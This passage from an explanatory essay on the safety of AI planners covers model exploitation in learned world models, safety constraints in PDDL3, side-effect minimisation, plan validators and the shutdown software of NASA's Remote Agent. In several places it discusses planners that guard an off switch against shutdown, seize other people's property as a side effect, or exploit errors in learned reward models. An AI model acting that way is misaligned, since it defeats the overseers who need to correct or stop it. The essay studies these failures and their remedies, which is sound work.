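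The evidence is mixed on whether strong search is dangerous in itself. Training on human writing should make language models more likely to produce human-like plans than a random draw would. Even a random draw, if it favoured short plans, would make unnecessary theft or sabotage less likely, because extra steps make a plan longer. But the programs that beat KataGo and the models that cheated at chess show that optimising for success can favour methods that few people would accept.

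Two commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* disagreed about how hard it would be to deliberately select good plans. One measured the difficulty in bits, where each bit is a yes-or-no answer that halves the remaining possibilities. Finding one good plan in 100 takes about 7 bits, and finding one in ten billion takes about 33. He saw no fundamental difference between the two cases, arguing that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can train a system to look for the good ones.

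The other objected that judging a single plan might take ten hours. If only one plan in 100 million were good, finding it by trial and error would take more than 100,000 years. The first replied that people could also rank bad plans, so a system could learn which direction is better before it found a good plan. He conceded that 33 bits was far too optimistic and guessed the real number was between 1,000 and 100,000, but he still expected this to be a matter of engineering and cost.

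His method requires people to recognise a bad plan when they see one. A dispatcher would spot the truck in the market square, but might miss a harmful step in a plan as long as the Riemann proof. The method also requires a system that can learn from their judgements. A classical planner can't, because it selects plans only by the goal and the costs in its file. If someone gave it a detailed enough model of the world, its plans would probably be more dangerous than those of a language model with the same range of actions, because nothing in its search would favour the plans a decent person would choose.

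## What goes wrong when the planner's model is wrong or learned?

A planner with a wrong model can produce a plan that fails, and a more thorough search can make this more likely. In the version of the delivery problem with travel times, the road from B to C takes 30 minutes and the whole plan takes 44. Suppose there is also a forest track from B to C that takes 300 minutes, but somebody typed 3 into the file. A search for the fastest plan chooses the track because the total according to the file is 17 minutes, but the trip actually takes 314.

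A mistake in the file that makes a good road look slow matters less, because the planner just uses the next best road. The chosen plan is therefore more likely than a random plan to depend on a mistake that makes it look better than it is.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. In one of their examples, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, but the chosen option is still worth 0.

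The table extends this to larger numbers of plans. The second column keeps the assumption that every plan is worth 0. In the last two columns, the plans' true values differ and also follow a standard normal distribution.

| Plans compared | Highest estimate if all plans are worth 0 | Highest estimate if plans differ | True value of the chosen plan if plans differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
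| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A larger search increases the overestimate whether or not the plans differ in true value. But if they do differ, it also finds better plans, because a high estimate partly reflects true value and partly reflects error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of their figures, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

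They recommended Bayesian methods to correct the estimates. In the simplest version, V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the error:

adjusted estimate = average + V / (V + E) × (estimate − average)

With V = E = 1, the correction halves an estimate of 4.6 to 2.3, which is the right answer. The order of the plans stays the same if every estimate is equally reliable, but otherwise it can change. With V = 1 and an average of 0, an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6. The correction requires knowing E for each plan. If the value used for E is too low for some plans, a large search will tend to find those plans.

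The curse by itself makes estimates too high but doesn't make the chosen plan worse. The chosen plan gets worse only if the model misjudges some plans much more than others. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would fail in reality but looks excellent because of a large error in the model. A planner that searches 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding one like this, while a planner that searches 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

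In the small forest track example, a person can find the wrong number in the file and correct it. A learned model's predictions depend on thousands or billions of network weights, so there is no single entry to correct.

### A game inside a neural network

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a program to play a shooting game without letting it practise in the game itself. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

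They went through five steps:

1. A program played the real game 10,000 times with random moves.
2. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from what had happened so far and the player's move.
4. An evolutionary search tried out many versions of a small controller in this predicted game and kept improving the ones that survived longest.
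5. The best controller then played the real game.

The search looked for a controller rather than a sequence of actions, but it selected by predicted results, as a planner does. In early experiments it found a controller whose movements sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it vanish, which no movement can do in the real game. The controller also received the second network's internal numbers as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

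Their remedy was to make the predicted game more random, using a setting called the temperature. The table gives average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the predicted game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | **1,092** |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves score 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures were slightly worse than chance. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it couldn't learn to dodge. Clever exploitation of the model therefore can't fully explain the low scores. At 1.15, the predicted game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the predicted game was too hard for the controller to learn much.

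The best temperature came from testing the controllers in the real game, which is safe with a video game but not with a truck on a crowded street. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case, describing the agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

### Keeping the search near the data

Learned models usually make their largest errors far from their training data, so most remedies discourage the search from going there.

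Researchers can detect unfamiliar situations with an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree about situations the data covers well and disagree about others. But if the data is faulty, they can also agree on the same mistake.

Another remedy is to simulate only a few steps at a time, since errors add up. If each predicted step had a 99% chance of being right, a 15-step run would be entirely right 86% of the time, and a 200-step run only 13% of the time. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method that combines an ensemble with short simulated runs, each starting from a situation that the program has met in the real environment.

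On a simulated hopping robot, MBPO worked best when the runs predicted by its model grew from 1 to 15 steps during training, though single-step runs gave much of the same benefit. Runs of 200 steps did worse, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate to be useful. The trained robot's real scores closely followed its predicted ones, so there was no sign that it was exploiting the model's errors. However, MBPO keeps collecting real data throughout training, and a short run cannot show a consequence that comes much later.

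If the program can't collect new data, it can pay a price for uncertainty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from the reward for each action *a* in a state *s*:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error, and λ sets how much that error counts. If u never underestimates the error and λ is large enough, the penalised score can't exceed the real one, so the program can't gain by exploiting the model's errors. Yu and colleagues proved this, but they said the estimate they used in practice, the largest uncertainty from any network in an ensemble, has no such guarantee. MOPO did well on varied data and less well on data from a single half-trained controller. On one such dataset, for a walking robot, it scored 17.8, while a method without a model scored 81.3.

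*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used a stricter rule. If four networks disagree too much about an action, the model sends the program to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and which carries a large penalty. In three of four tasks, the robots improved steadily with this rule, but without it they began to perform worse after a few hundred rounds of training. The amount of improvement depended on the data. The hopping robot scored 3,642 after learning from a half-trained controller's recordings and 2,354 after learning from random movements.

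MOReL limits what a planner can do with a learned model, much as the closed-world assumption does for a classical planner, by treating whatever the data doesn't cover as a dead end. But this limit depends on how reliable the model's predictions are, not on how harmful an action is. If the recorded drivers often cut through the market square, the model will predict that route accurately and MOReL will allow it, even if driving there is harmful.

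### Large world models

Newer world models learn from far more video, and most of those that researchers use for planning are *latent*, meaning they predict a numerical summary of the next image, not the image itself. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned from a large collection of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. To plan, it takes a picture of the desired result and searches for movements whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture. The arm makes only the first movement, which can bring it at most about 13 cm closer to its target, and then the program takes a new picture and plans again. Limiting the size of each movement and replanning after it both reduce the damage a single wrong prediction can do.

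Planners still exploit errors in models of this type. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested three published latent models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which plan much as V-JEPA 2 does. In each round, the usual search tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and draws the next 300 from around those. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round to see whether more search helped.

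In one task, an agent has to get through a door into another room. The table shows how often DINO-WM's plan succeeded.

| Search | Success |
|---|---|
| 11 rounds | 56% |
| 30 rounds | 39% |
| 60 rounds | 28% |
| 30 rounds, no actions larger than those in the training data | 52% |
| 30 rounds, penalty when an ensemble disagrees | 61% |
| 30 rounds, round-trip check | 76% |
| 30 rounds, model retrained on corrected data | **82%** |

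The predicted result kept improving while the real one got worse. After 30 rounds, the search failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in earlier rounds. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, this figure ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six, so exploitation is common but not inevitable.

Tian and colleagues traced the problem in the door task to the training data. In the recorded images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both, so it underestimated how far an action would move the agent. The search found plans with overly large movements that worked only in the model's mistaken predictions. An ordinary test of the model's accuracy had shown nothing unusual.

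The model's own output didn't reliably reveal the bad plans either. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted result scored 0.51 at telling failed plans from successful ones in this task, and no other measure based on the predictions scored above 0.63 in either task examined. The round-trip check instead uses a small extra network to infer what movements would lead from each predicted state to the next, and penalizes the plan if these don't match its own movements. The check helped in all seven combinations that needed it, but success fell somewhat in most of the others.

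Planning again after seeing the result also helps a lot. When the search stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could make a second plan, success in the door task rose to 88%, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

Planning can also fail without exploitation. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that one model's plans reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and that wrong predictions were not the cause. According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planning fails when the target lies beyond the steps the model simulates, even if every prediction is perfect.

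Other systems use a world model for training, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without practising in the real game. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 first learned to imitate recorded play, then improved by trial and error inside the model. During this second stage, a penalty kept its behaviour close to that of a frozen copy of the imitator. Such a penalty discourages strange strategies that work only in the model. It also favours plans like those in the recordings, whereas a classical planner's search does not.

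Robotics researchers have also encountered exploitation. *WoVR* (2026) warns that a video model can show a robot succeeding when it would fail, and that training then rewards the robot for producing such errors. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot that should have grasped a cube learned to move in front of it instead, because the first version of the model represented the positions poorly. The researchers refined the model with more data from the robot's attempts, and the grasping improved. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a similar remedy for planners, adding the planner's own action sequences to the training data.

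### Goals for models that nobody wrote

Even an accurate learned model creates a problem for the person who states the goal. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) that people have usually written a planner's model and its goal together. The two are then "in harmony", meaning the goal covers exactly the parts of the modelled state that somebody wants to change. The delivery file is an example, since its goal leaves open only where the truck ends up.

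Suppose a haulage firm instead learns a model from a year of camera and satellite data. It may contain thousands of fluents about gates, pedestrians, noise and other people's vehicles. A user who has never seen the list types "packages at C". Klassen and colleagues describe six situations in which such a goal may leave out something that matters:

1. The model is accurate, but the user doesn't think of the side effect. Someone who tells a robot to cross a room may forget about the vase in its way. Writing the model by hand might have reminded them.
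2. The user misunderstands what a fluent refers to. A learned fluent called "small" may not apply to the objects that the user would call small.
3. The user doesn't know that a fluent exists. The model may have one for "gate blocked", but nobody will mention it in a goal without knowing that it is there.
4. The model has no fluent for the side effect, so the user can't directly rule it out even after thinking of it.
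5. The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the user relies on this. Ruling it out in the goal might not help, because the planner would still predict that it won't happen.
6. The user expects common sense. A human dispatcher knows without being told that deliveries must not injure anyone. Learned models may bring planning to more untrained users, and software that turns ordinary sentences into formal goals may strengthen the expectation.

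Some of these problems also occur with hand-written models. For example, the file the planner used when it sent a truck through the market square had no fluent for the shoppers. Learning mainly adds the danger that users don't know what their own model contains. The paper argues a position and reports no experiments, so how often this happens in practice is an open question.

Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned models. A planner can avoid breaking a vase only if its model represents the vase, and a general-purpose model with a large vocabulary is more likely to include it. The planner could then look for plans that change as few fluents as possible, even if the user never mentioned vases. This works only if the model learns more than its task requires, and some training, such as MuZero's, doesn't encourage that.

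Giving the planner a picture of the goal, as in V-JEPA 2, partly avoids the problem. A picture of the finished task also shows the vase intact, so a plan that breaks the vase ends further from the goal. But breaking a small vase changes only a small part of the picture, and the picture doesn't show anything outside the frame.

### Plans that fail and plans that work too well

A wrong or learned model can therefore lead to a plan that doesn't work, as when the controller tried to make fireballs vanish, or to one that works but has effects nobody wanted, as when the truck delivers both packages but leaves a gate blocked.

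Plans that don't work can still hurt people. A robot arm that moves twice as far as the model predicts might hit someone. But such plans don't make a program a dangerous agent, because whatever they gain exists only in the model. A program that exploits errors in its model might "acquire" a thousand trucks that don't exist. Failures also tend to be visible. When the package doesn't arrive at C, for example, the program or its users can plan again or correct the model.

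Plans that reach the goal but have unwanted side effects are much more relevant to dangerous agency than plans that fail. Taking a neighbour's truck or guarding an off switch would be such a side effect. The goal test doesn't detect it, because the packages still arrive. Replanning doesn't help either, because nothing has failed. As models become more accurate, plans that include such steps become more likely to succeed.

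The two failures can combine when a learned model predicts what people will approve of as well as what will happen. Tian and colleagues expect searches to exploit errors in learned reward models just as they exploit errors in models of movement. If the model is right about the trucks but wrong about approval, the search may find a plan that works perfectly and is rated highly by the model, but that people would have rejected.

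The systems described here have little scope for any of this, because they move a robot arm a few centimetres at a time or play a video game. But the usual remedies for model exploitation would not prevent it in a system with a wider range of actions. Suppose the training data shows operators switching off a machine hundreds of times. The model will predict very reliably when operators will switch the machine off and what stops them from doing so, and a penalty for uncertainty will not lower the score of a plan that uses these predictions.

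## Can safety conditions be written into the planning language?

People can rule out harmful steps by telling the planner what it must not do on the way to its goal. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked out how a classical planner could follow such instructions. The title refers to the rule in Isaac Asimov's stories that a robot must above all not injure people. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

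### Leaving things alone and putting them back

Weld and Etzioni introduced two kinds of constraint. In the definitions below, C is a condition, s₀ is the initial state, and s₁ to sₙ are the states after each action in the plan.

- dont-disturb(C): if C is true in s₀, it must be true in all of s₁, …, sₙ.
- restore(C): if C is true in s₀, it must be true in sₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false.

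To protect the documents, the user could write dont-disturb("f is on tape or f exists"), which applies separately to every file f. The program may then delete a file only if there is a copy on tape.

The planner builds its plan by adding one action at a time. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Deleting a file called paper.tex breaks the constraint above if the file isn't on tape. The planner has four possible responses:

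| Response | What the planner does | In the case of paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Adds the action, because its effect was already true at the start | Impossible, since the file exists |
| Confront | Adds the action and avoids the circumstances in which it has the effect | Impossible, since deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | Adds the action and makes sure that the effect does no harm | Copies the file to tape first |
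| Refuse | Leaves the action out and looks for another | Frees space in some other way |

The test takes little computation, because its running time grows only with the number of effects times the length of the constraint. Its influence on the search is harder to predict, since refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine but may make the first acceptable plan much longer.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's goal, so the program must refuse the order if it can't free enough space safely. The goal in turn takes priority over restore constraints. To satisfy those, the planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds steps that tidy up. For example, it might decompress old mail files to search them and compress them again afterwards. If it finds no way to tidy something up, it gives up on restoring that item.

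Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered covering this by letting each constraint specify whom it binds, so that a program could also enforce it against "everyone". They expected users to find this extremely annoying, and feared that the program might undo things people wanted or spend all its time looking for dangers. Such a constraint would also bring the planner closer to dangerous agency, because a planner that must stop other people from breaking a barrier, rather than just avoid breaking it itself, has a reason to interfere with them.

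### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) added trajectory constraints to the standard planning language. The examples in this table use the delivery problem with a barrier between B and C.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | The barrier is always in place. |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | At some point, somebody holds a permit. |
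| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | The truck visits B only once. |
| sometime-before φ ψ | If φ is ever true, ψ was true in an earlier state | Somebody held a permit before the truck reached C. |
| within *t* φ | φ becomes true within *t* steps | Package 1 is at C after at most 8 steps. |

Gerevini and Long let programmers put constraints in the domain file as well as the problem file, because some rules, such as laws and operating procedures, apply to every plan in a domain even though it is physically possible to break them. Spacecraft operators call such rules flight rules.

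The barrier shows why a goal can't do the same job. The shortest plan removes the barrier and leaves it that way. Suppose the user adds "barrier in place" to the goal, and the programmer adds an action for rebuilding the barrier from C. The shortest plan now has eight steps:

1. Drive from A to B.
2. Load package 1.
3. Load package 2.
4. **Remove barrier.**
5. Drive from B to C.
6. **Rebuild barrier.**
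7. Unload package 1.
8. Unload package 2.

The goal test checks only the last state, in which the barrier is back. Between steps 4 and 6, anyone could have driven through. To prevent this, the user can write:

```
(:constraints (always (barrier-in-place)))
```

This rules out step 4, and the shortest remaining plan is the nine-step one that gets a permit.

A restore constraint would allow the eight-step plan, while dont-disturb would force the planner to use the permit plan. If nobody had written the action for rebuilding, the first phase of the two-phase method might still remove the barrier. The second phase would then fail because no action could put it back, even though the permit plan would have left the barrier alone. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this weakness but said it hadn't arisen in the cases they had investigated, because most actions there were easy to reverse.

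The operator "always" is slightly stricter than dont-disturb. If a storm has already knocked the barrier down, no plan can satisfy "always barrier in place", but dont-disturb would let the truck drive through. This makes dont-disturb constraints easier to combine. They cannot contradict each other, because a plan that does nothing satisfies all of them.

### Constraints with a price

PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called *preferences*. A plan may violate a preference, but at a cost that the user sets. Suppose the planner minimises

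cost = number of steps + *w* × (1 if the barrier is ever removed, otherwise 0)

Removing the barrier costs 7 + *w* and getting a permit costs 9, so the planner leaves the barrier alone only if *w* is greater than 2. A preference therefore protects the barrier only if its weight is greater than the cost saved by removing the barrier.

The wording of a preference also affects how violations are counted. In an example from Gerevini and Long, tourists should visit Paris. If the user writes a single preference that every tourist visits Paris, the violation count is 1 whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do. If the user writes one preference per tourist, the count rises by 1 for each tourist who misses Paris.

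Suppose a road has 20 barriers, and removing one takes two fewer steps than getting a permit for it. If a single preference of weight 10 covers the whole set, the planner removes all 20, because that saves 40 steps and adds a penalty of only 10. It removes none if each barrier has its own preference of weight 10, since each removal would then add a penalty of 10 to save two steps.

### How a planner keeps track of a constraint

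An ordinary planner looks only at the present state, so it needs a record of the past to tell whether a plan has violated a constraint. The usual solution is to translate the constraint into a *finite automaton*, a small machine that is always in one of a few conditions and changes condition according to fixed rules. For the rule that somebody must have held a permit before the truck reached C, it has three:

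| Present condition | If the truck is at C | If somebody holds a permit and the truck isn't at C | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permit so far | Rule broken | Permit seen | No permit so far |
| Permit seen | Permit seen | Permit seen | Permit seen |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The translation adds the automaton's state to the planning problem as extra fluents, which each action updates along with the other facts. The goal then also requires that the rule isn't broken. An automaton for "always" needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". Each such automaton can double the number of states in the planning problem, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024.

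*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't use automata. For each action, the method works out what must be true beforehand to avoid permanently violating the constraint, and adds this to the action's preconditions. If the constraint is that a barrier must stay in place, removing the barrier always violates it, so the action "remove barrier" gets a precondition that nothing can satisfy, which has the same effect as deleting the action from the file.

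With either method, a correct planner cannot return a plan that violates a hard constraint, however long it searches. Such a constraint can also forbid resistance to shutdown. In the example where a supervisor switches off the computer when the truck reaches C, the plan included guarding the switch because unloading required the computer. With the constraint "the switch is never guarded", the planner would report that no plan exists, so the packages would stay where they are.

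A badly chosen constraint can instead make the planner guard the switch. Suppose unloading doesn't require the computer, so a plan doesn't need to guard the switch. If somebody then adds "computer always on" as a safety rule, perhaps to keep a monitoring program running, every valid plan has to guard the switch.

### Minimising side effects

A constraint protects only what it mentions. If the model also has an action for driving from B to C across a farmer's field, the planner can satisfy "always barrier in place" with a six-step plan that ruins the crops. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), looked for a way to protect things that the user hasn't thought of. They count side effects only within the model, and their planner minimises one of three quantities:

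- *Fluent side effects*: the number of fluents that have changed by the end although the goal didn't ask for it.
- *Goal side effects*: the number of goals that other agents could have reached before the plan but can't reach after it.
- *Policy side effects*: the number of goals that other agents can no longer reach in the way they would have done before.

Computing the first quantity doesn't require knowing what anyone wants, but the results can be odd. The table shows the quantity for each of the three plans for the barrier problem.

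| Plan | Steps | Barrier in place at the end | Barrier always in place | Fluent side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the barrier | 7 | No | No | 6 |
| Remove and rebuild it | 8 | Yes | No | **4** |
| Get a permit | 9 | Yes | Yes | 5 |

All three plans change four fluents that the goal doesn't mention: the truck is at C instead of A, and neither package is at B. The first plan also changes "barrier in place" and "road clear". The permit plan also changes "permit held", so it scores worse than the plan that tears the barrier down and puts it back. Klassen and colleagues note that counting fluents doesn't identify which changes are bad.

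They therefore preferred to judge a plan by how it affects others. In their Canadian wildlife domain, a robot truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory. It leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square, but the truck can clean up to three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. An ordinary plan takes the direct route and blocks all three goals. A plan with the fewest goal side effects chooses which squares to clean so that it blocks only one.

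To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues turn each task into an ordinary planning problem with costs. For fluent side effects, the planner must check off every fluent after reaching the goal. Checking off a changed fluent adds 1 to the plan's cost and checking off an unchanged one adds nothing, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest side effects. For goal side effects, the planner must also plan for the other agents, starting from the state it has left behind, and each goal it can't reach for them adds to the cost.

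The table shows results for the wildlife domain and for adapted versions of two standard domains, in which robots paint floor tiles or put crates into storage.

| Problem | Goals blocked by an ordinary plan | By a plan with the fewest fluent side effects | By a plan with the fewest goal side effects | Planning time for the three, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.5, 20.2, 38.0 |
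| Floor tiles (a) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.5, 16.9, 56.4 |
| Floor tiles (c) | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5, 18.5, 97.2 |
| Storage (c) | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.4, 7.0, 16.2 |

In the wildlife domain, minimising fluent side effects reduced them from 17 to 13 but didn't help any animals. In one of the floor tile problems, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Minimising goal side effects worked better, but on very small problems it took up to about 200 times as long as ordinary planning. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in the storage problem, translating it took about 50 seconds instead of one, although the extra objects were irrelevant.

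The method also needs a list of goals that others might have, which the researchers wrote by hand. A user could add "computer off" as a possible goal of the supervisor, provided the model includes an action that lets the supervisor switch the computer off. Disabling the switch would then count as a side effect. But Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the listed goals may mean obstructing others, and that somebody could use the same techniques to make a planner restrict other agents on purpose.

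### What a validator proves

A user who doesn't trust a planner can check its plans with a separate program. The best-known is VAL, which takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan. Such a validator goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and updating the state. It then checks that the sequence of states satisfies every constraint and that the last state satisfies the goal. The check is fast because it involves no search, and it works whether the plan came from a classical planner, a language model or a person. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used VAL to select training examples for a language model, keeping only the plans it accepted. One constraint they describe is that no block may ever rest on a fragile block.

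If VAL accepts a plan, the plan will work and respect the constraints, provided that the world behaves exactly as the domain file describes. VAL doesn't check whether it does. If the barrier was there because the bridge behind it was unsafe, VAL would accept the permit plan with the constraint "always barrier in place", and the truck would still drive onto the bridge. A constraint such as "never drive onto an unsafe bridge" would help only if the model had a fluent for the bridge's condition and its value in the file were correct.

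*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often valid plans fail when carried out. Two versions of a small language model planned block-stacking tasks for a desktop robot arm, with 30 trials each. The arm carried out only the plans that a validator accepted, 17 from one version and 19 from the other. Of these 36 plans, 9 failed, either because the arm placed a block inaccurately or because the stack grew beyond its reach. The planning model had no fluents for precision or reach.

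In their paper on learned models, Klassen and colleagues also count changes in the real world that the planner's model fails to predict. They point to an older proposal in which the planner offers several different plans and the user picks one. Someone who knows about the bridge could then reject a plan that uses it, even if the model cannot represent the problem. This takes more human time than running a validator.

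### Constraints from language models

Few users can write PDDL3, so researchers have tried having language models translate ordinary sentences into formal language. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, 2025) wrote 100 one-sentence constraints for each of two simple domains, stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. One constraint was that no stack may be more than one block high once work begins. The models either planned directly or wrote a formal description for a solver. VAL checked the resulting plans against a correct description written by people.

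Adding the sentence often halved the success rate. The rate fell by about 30% even for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash. Models also did worse writing PDDL3 than plain PDDL, although only PDDL3 has operators for constraints. They made more syntax errors, probably because their training text contained little PDDL3, and they often misused the constraints section or left it out.

A missing constraint is more dangerous than a syntax error, which does little harm because the planner can't read the file. In the experiment, VAL had a correct description to check against. A user who relies on a language model to write the constraints has no such description, so VAL would check the plan against the faulty file and accept it.

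Models also make mistakes when they get correct constraints and have to follow them. Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LexiCon*, automatically add PDDL3 constraints to planning problems and translate the result into plain English. In one problem, an agent can reach a red ball in 4 steps, but needs 14 if a green door must stay locked and it also has to move a box. The share of block-stacking problems for which OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan fell quickly as they added constraints:

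| Number of constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

This measure is strict because it counts a valid plan with one unnecessary step as a failure. But with ten constraints, most of the models tested usually failed to find any valid plan.

Xu and colleagues tested newer models on 200 tasks with constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31.0%. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so these figures probably understate what they can do. The validator classified only one of the 400 plans as a safety violation, but it stops at the first error. It therefore never checked the safety of the 73% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans and 55.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's that contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

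Training helped a lot. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on valid plans for tasks without constraints, and 80% of its plans that reached the goal violated a constraint. When they trained it on tasks where the constraint ruled out the obvious plan, the share fell to 0.8%. Further training with the validator's output as a reward raised the success rate of their largest model to 76%. The validator can reject the other 24% of plans before they are executed.

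A validator can only enforce rules that someone has stated. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the model has to infer the rule. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can achieve the goal by putting the knife on the table or in a drawer. The drawer takes more steps but keeps the knife from the child. The models were given the information that a child was nearby, but not which actions were dangerous. The researchers had written the dangers into a version of the domain file that was hidden from the models, and a validator used that file to check each plan.

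Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of 1,044 difficult tasks, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. The safest of the 23 models, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, still triggered a danger in nearly one in five of its working plans. Among 18 openly available models, the share of tasks with a working plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size. The share in which a model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked, rose much more slowly and stayed between 38% and 57%. The models did worse as the number of extra steps needed for the safe plan increased.

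## How were planners supervised in spaceflight and military logistics?

Engineers who let planners run spacecraft wrote safety rules into the planners' models. They also limited which commands a planner could give, tested it in simulators and kept a way to switch it off. When a planner ran on the ground, people could check its plan before anyone carried it out. A planner on a distant spacecraft often has to act without approval, because a radio signal can take about twenty minutes to reach a rover on Mars.

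### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. Operators normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands. Remote Agent received goals instead and worked out the commands itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the only two goals in its file: spend an hour a day working out the probe's position, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

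Remote Agent had three main parts:

- The *planner* searched for a schedule of tasks that would achieve the goals. To work out its position, the probe had to photograph asteroids, so the planner scheduled the photographs and, if the camera was pointing the wrong way, a turn.
- The *executive* broke each task down into commands, sent them one at a time and checked that they had worked.
- *Livingstone*, the fault diagnosis program, compared the commands with sensor readings to infer the state of the equipment, and suggested repairs.

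If a repair didn't help, the executive put the probe into a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner. If the problem was too serious for that, the software stopped trying to fix it and waited for help from Earth, according to the NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory announcement *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

The executive could even reverse the shutdown of a device. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, a goal requires a device to stay on for a certain period, and if the executive finds the device off during that time, it turns it back on. Omohundro predicted that a chess robot would similarly protect its own power supply. But Remote Agent could command only the ion engine, the camera, the navigation and steering systems, and some power switches, not the software that could stop it.

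That software was the RAX manager, a small part of the probe's ordinary flight software, and every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the probe passed through it. A single command, either from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, was enough to make the manager cut off these messages and then end the Remote Agent program. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, considered this an important reason why the mission's managers agreed to the experiment.

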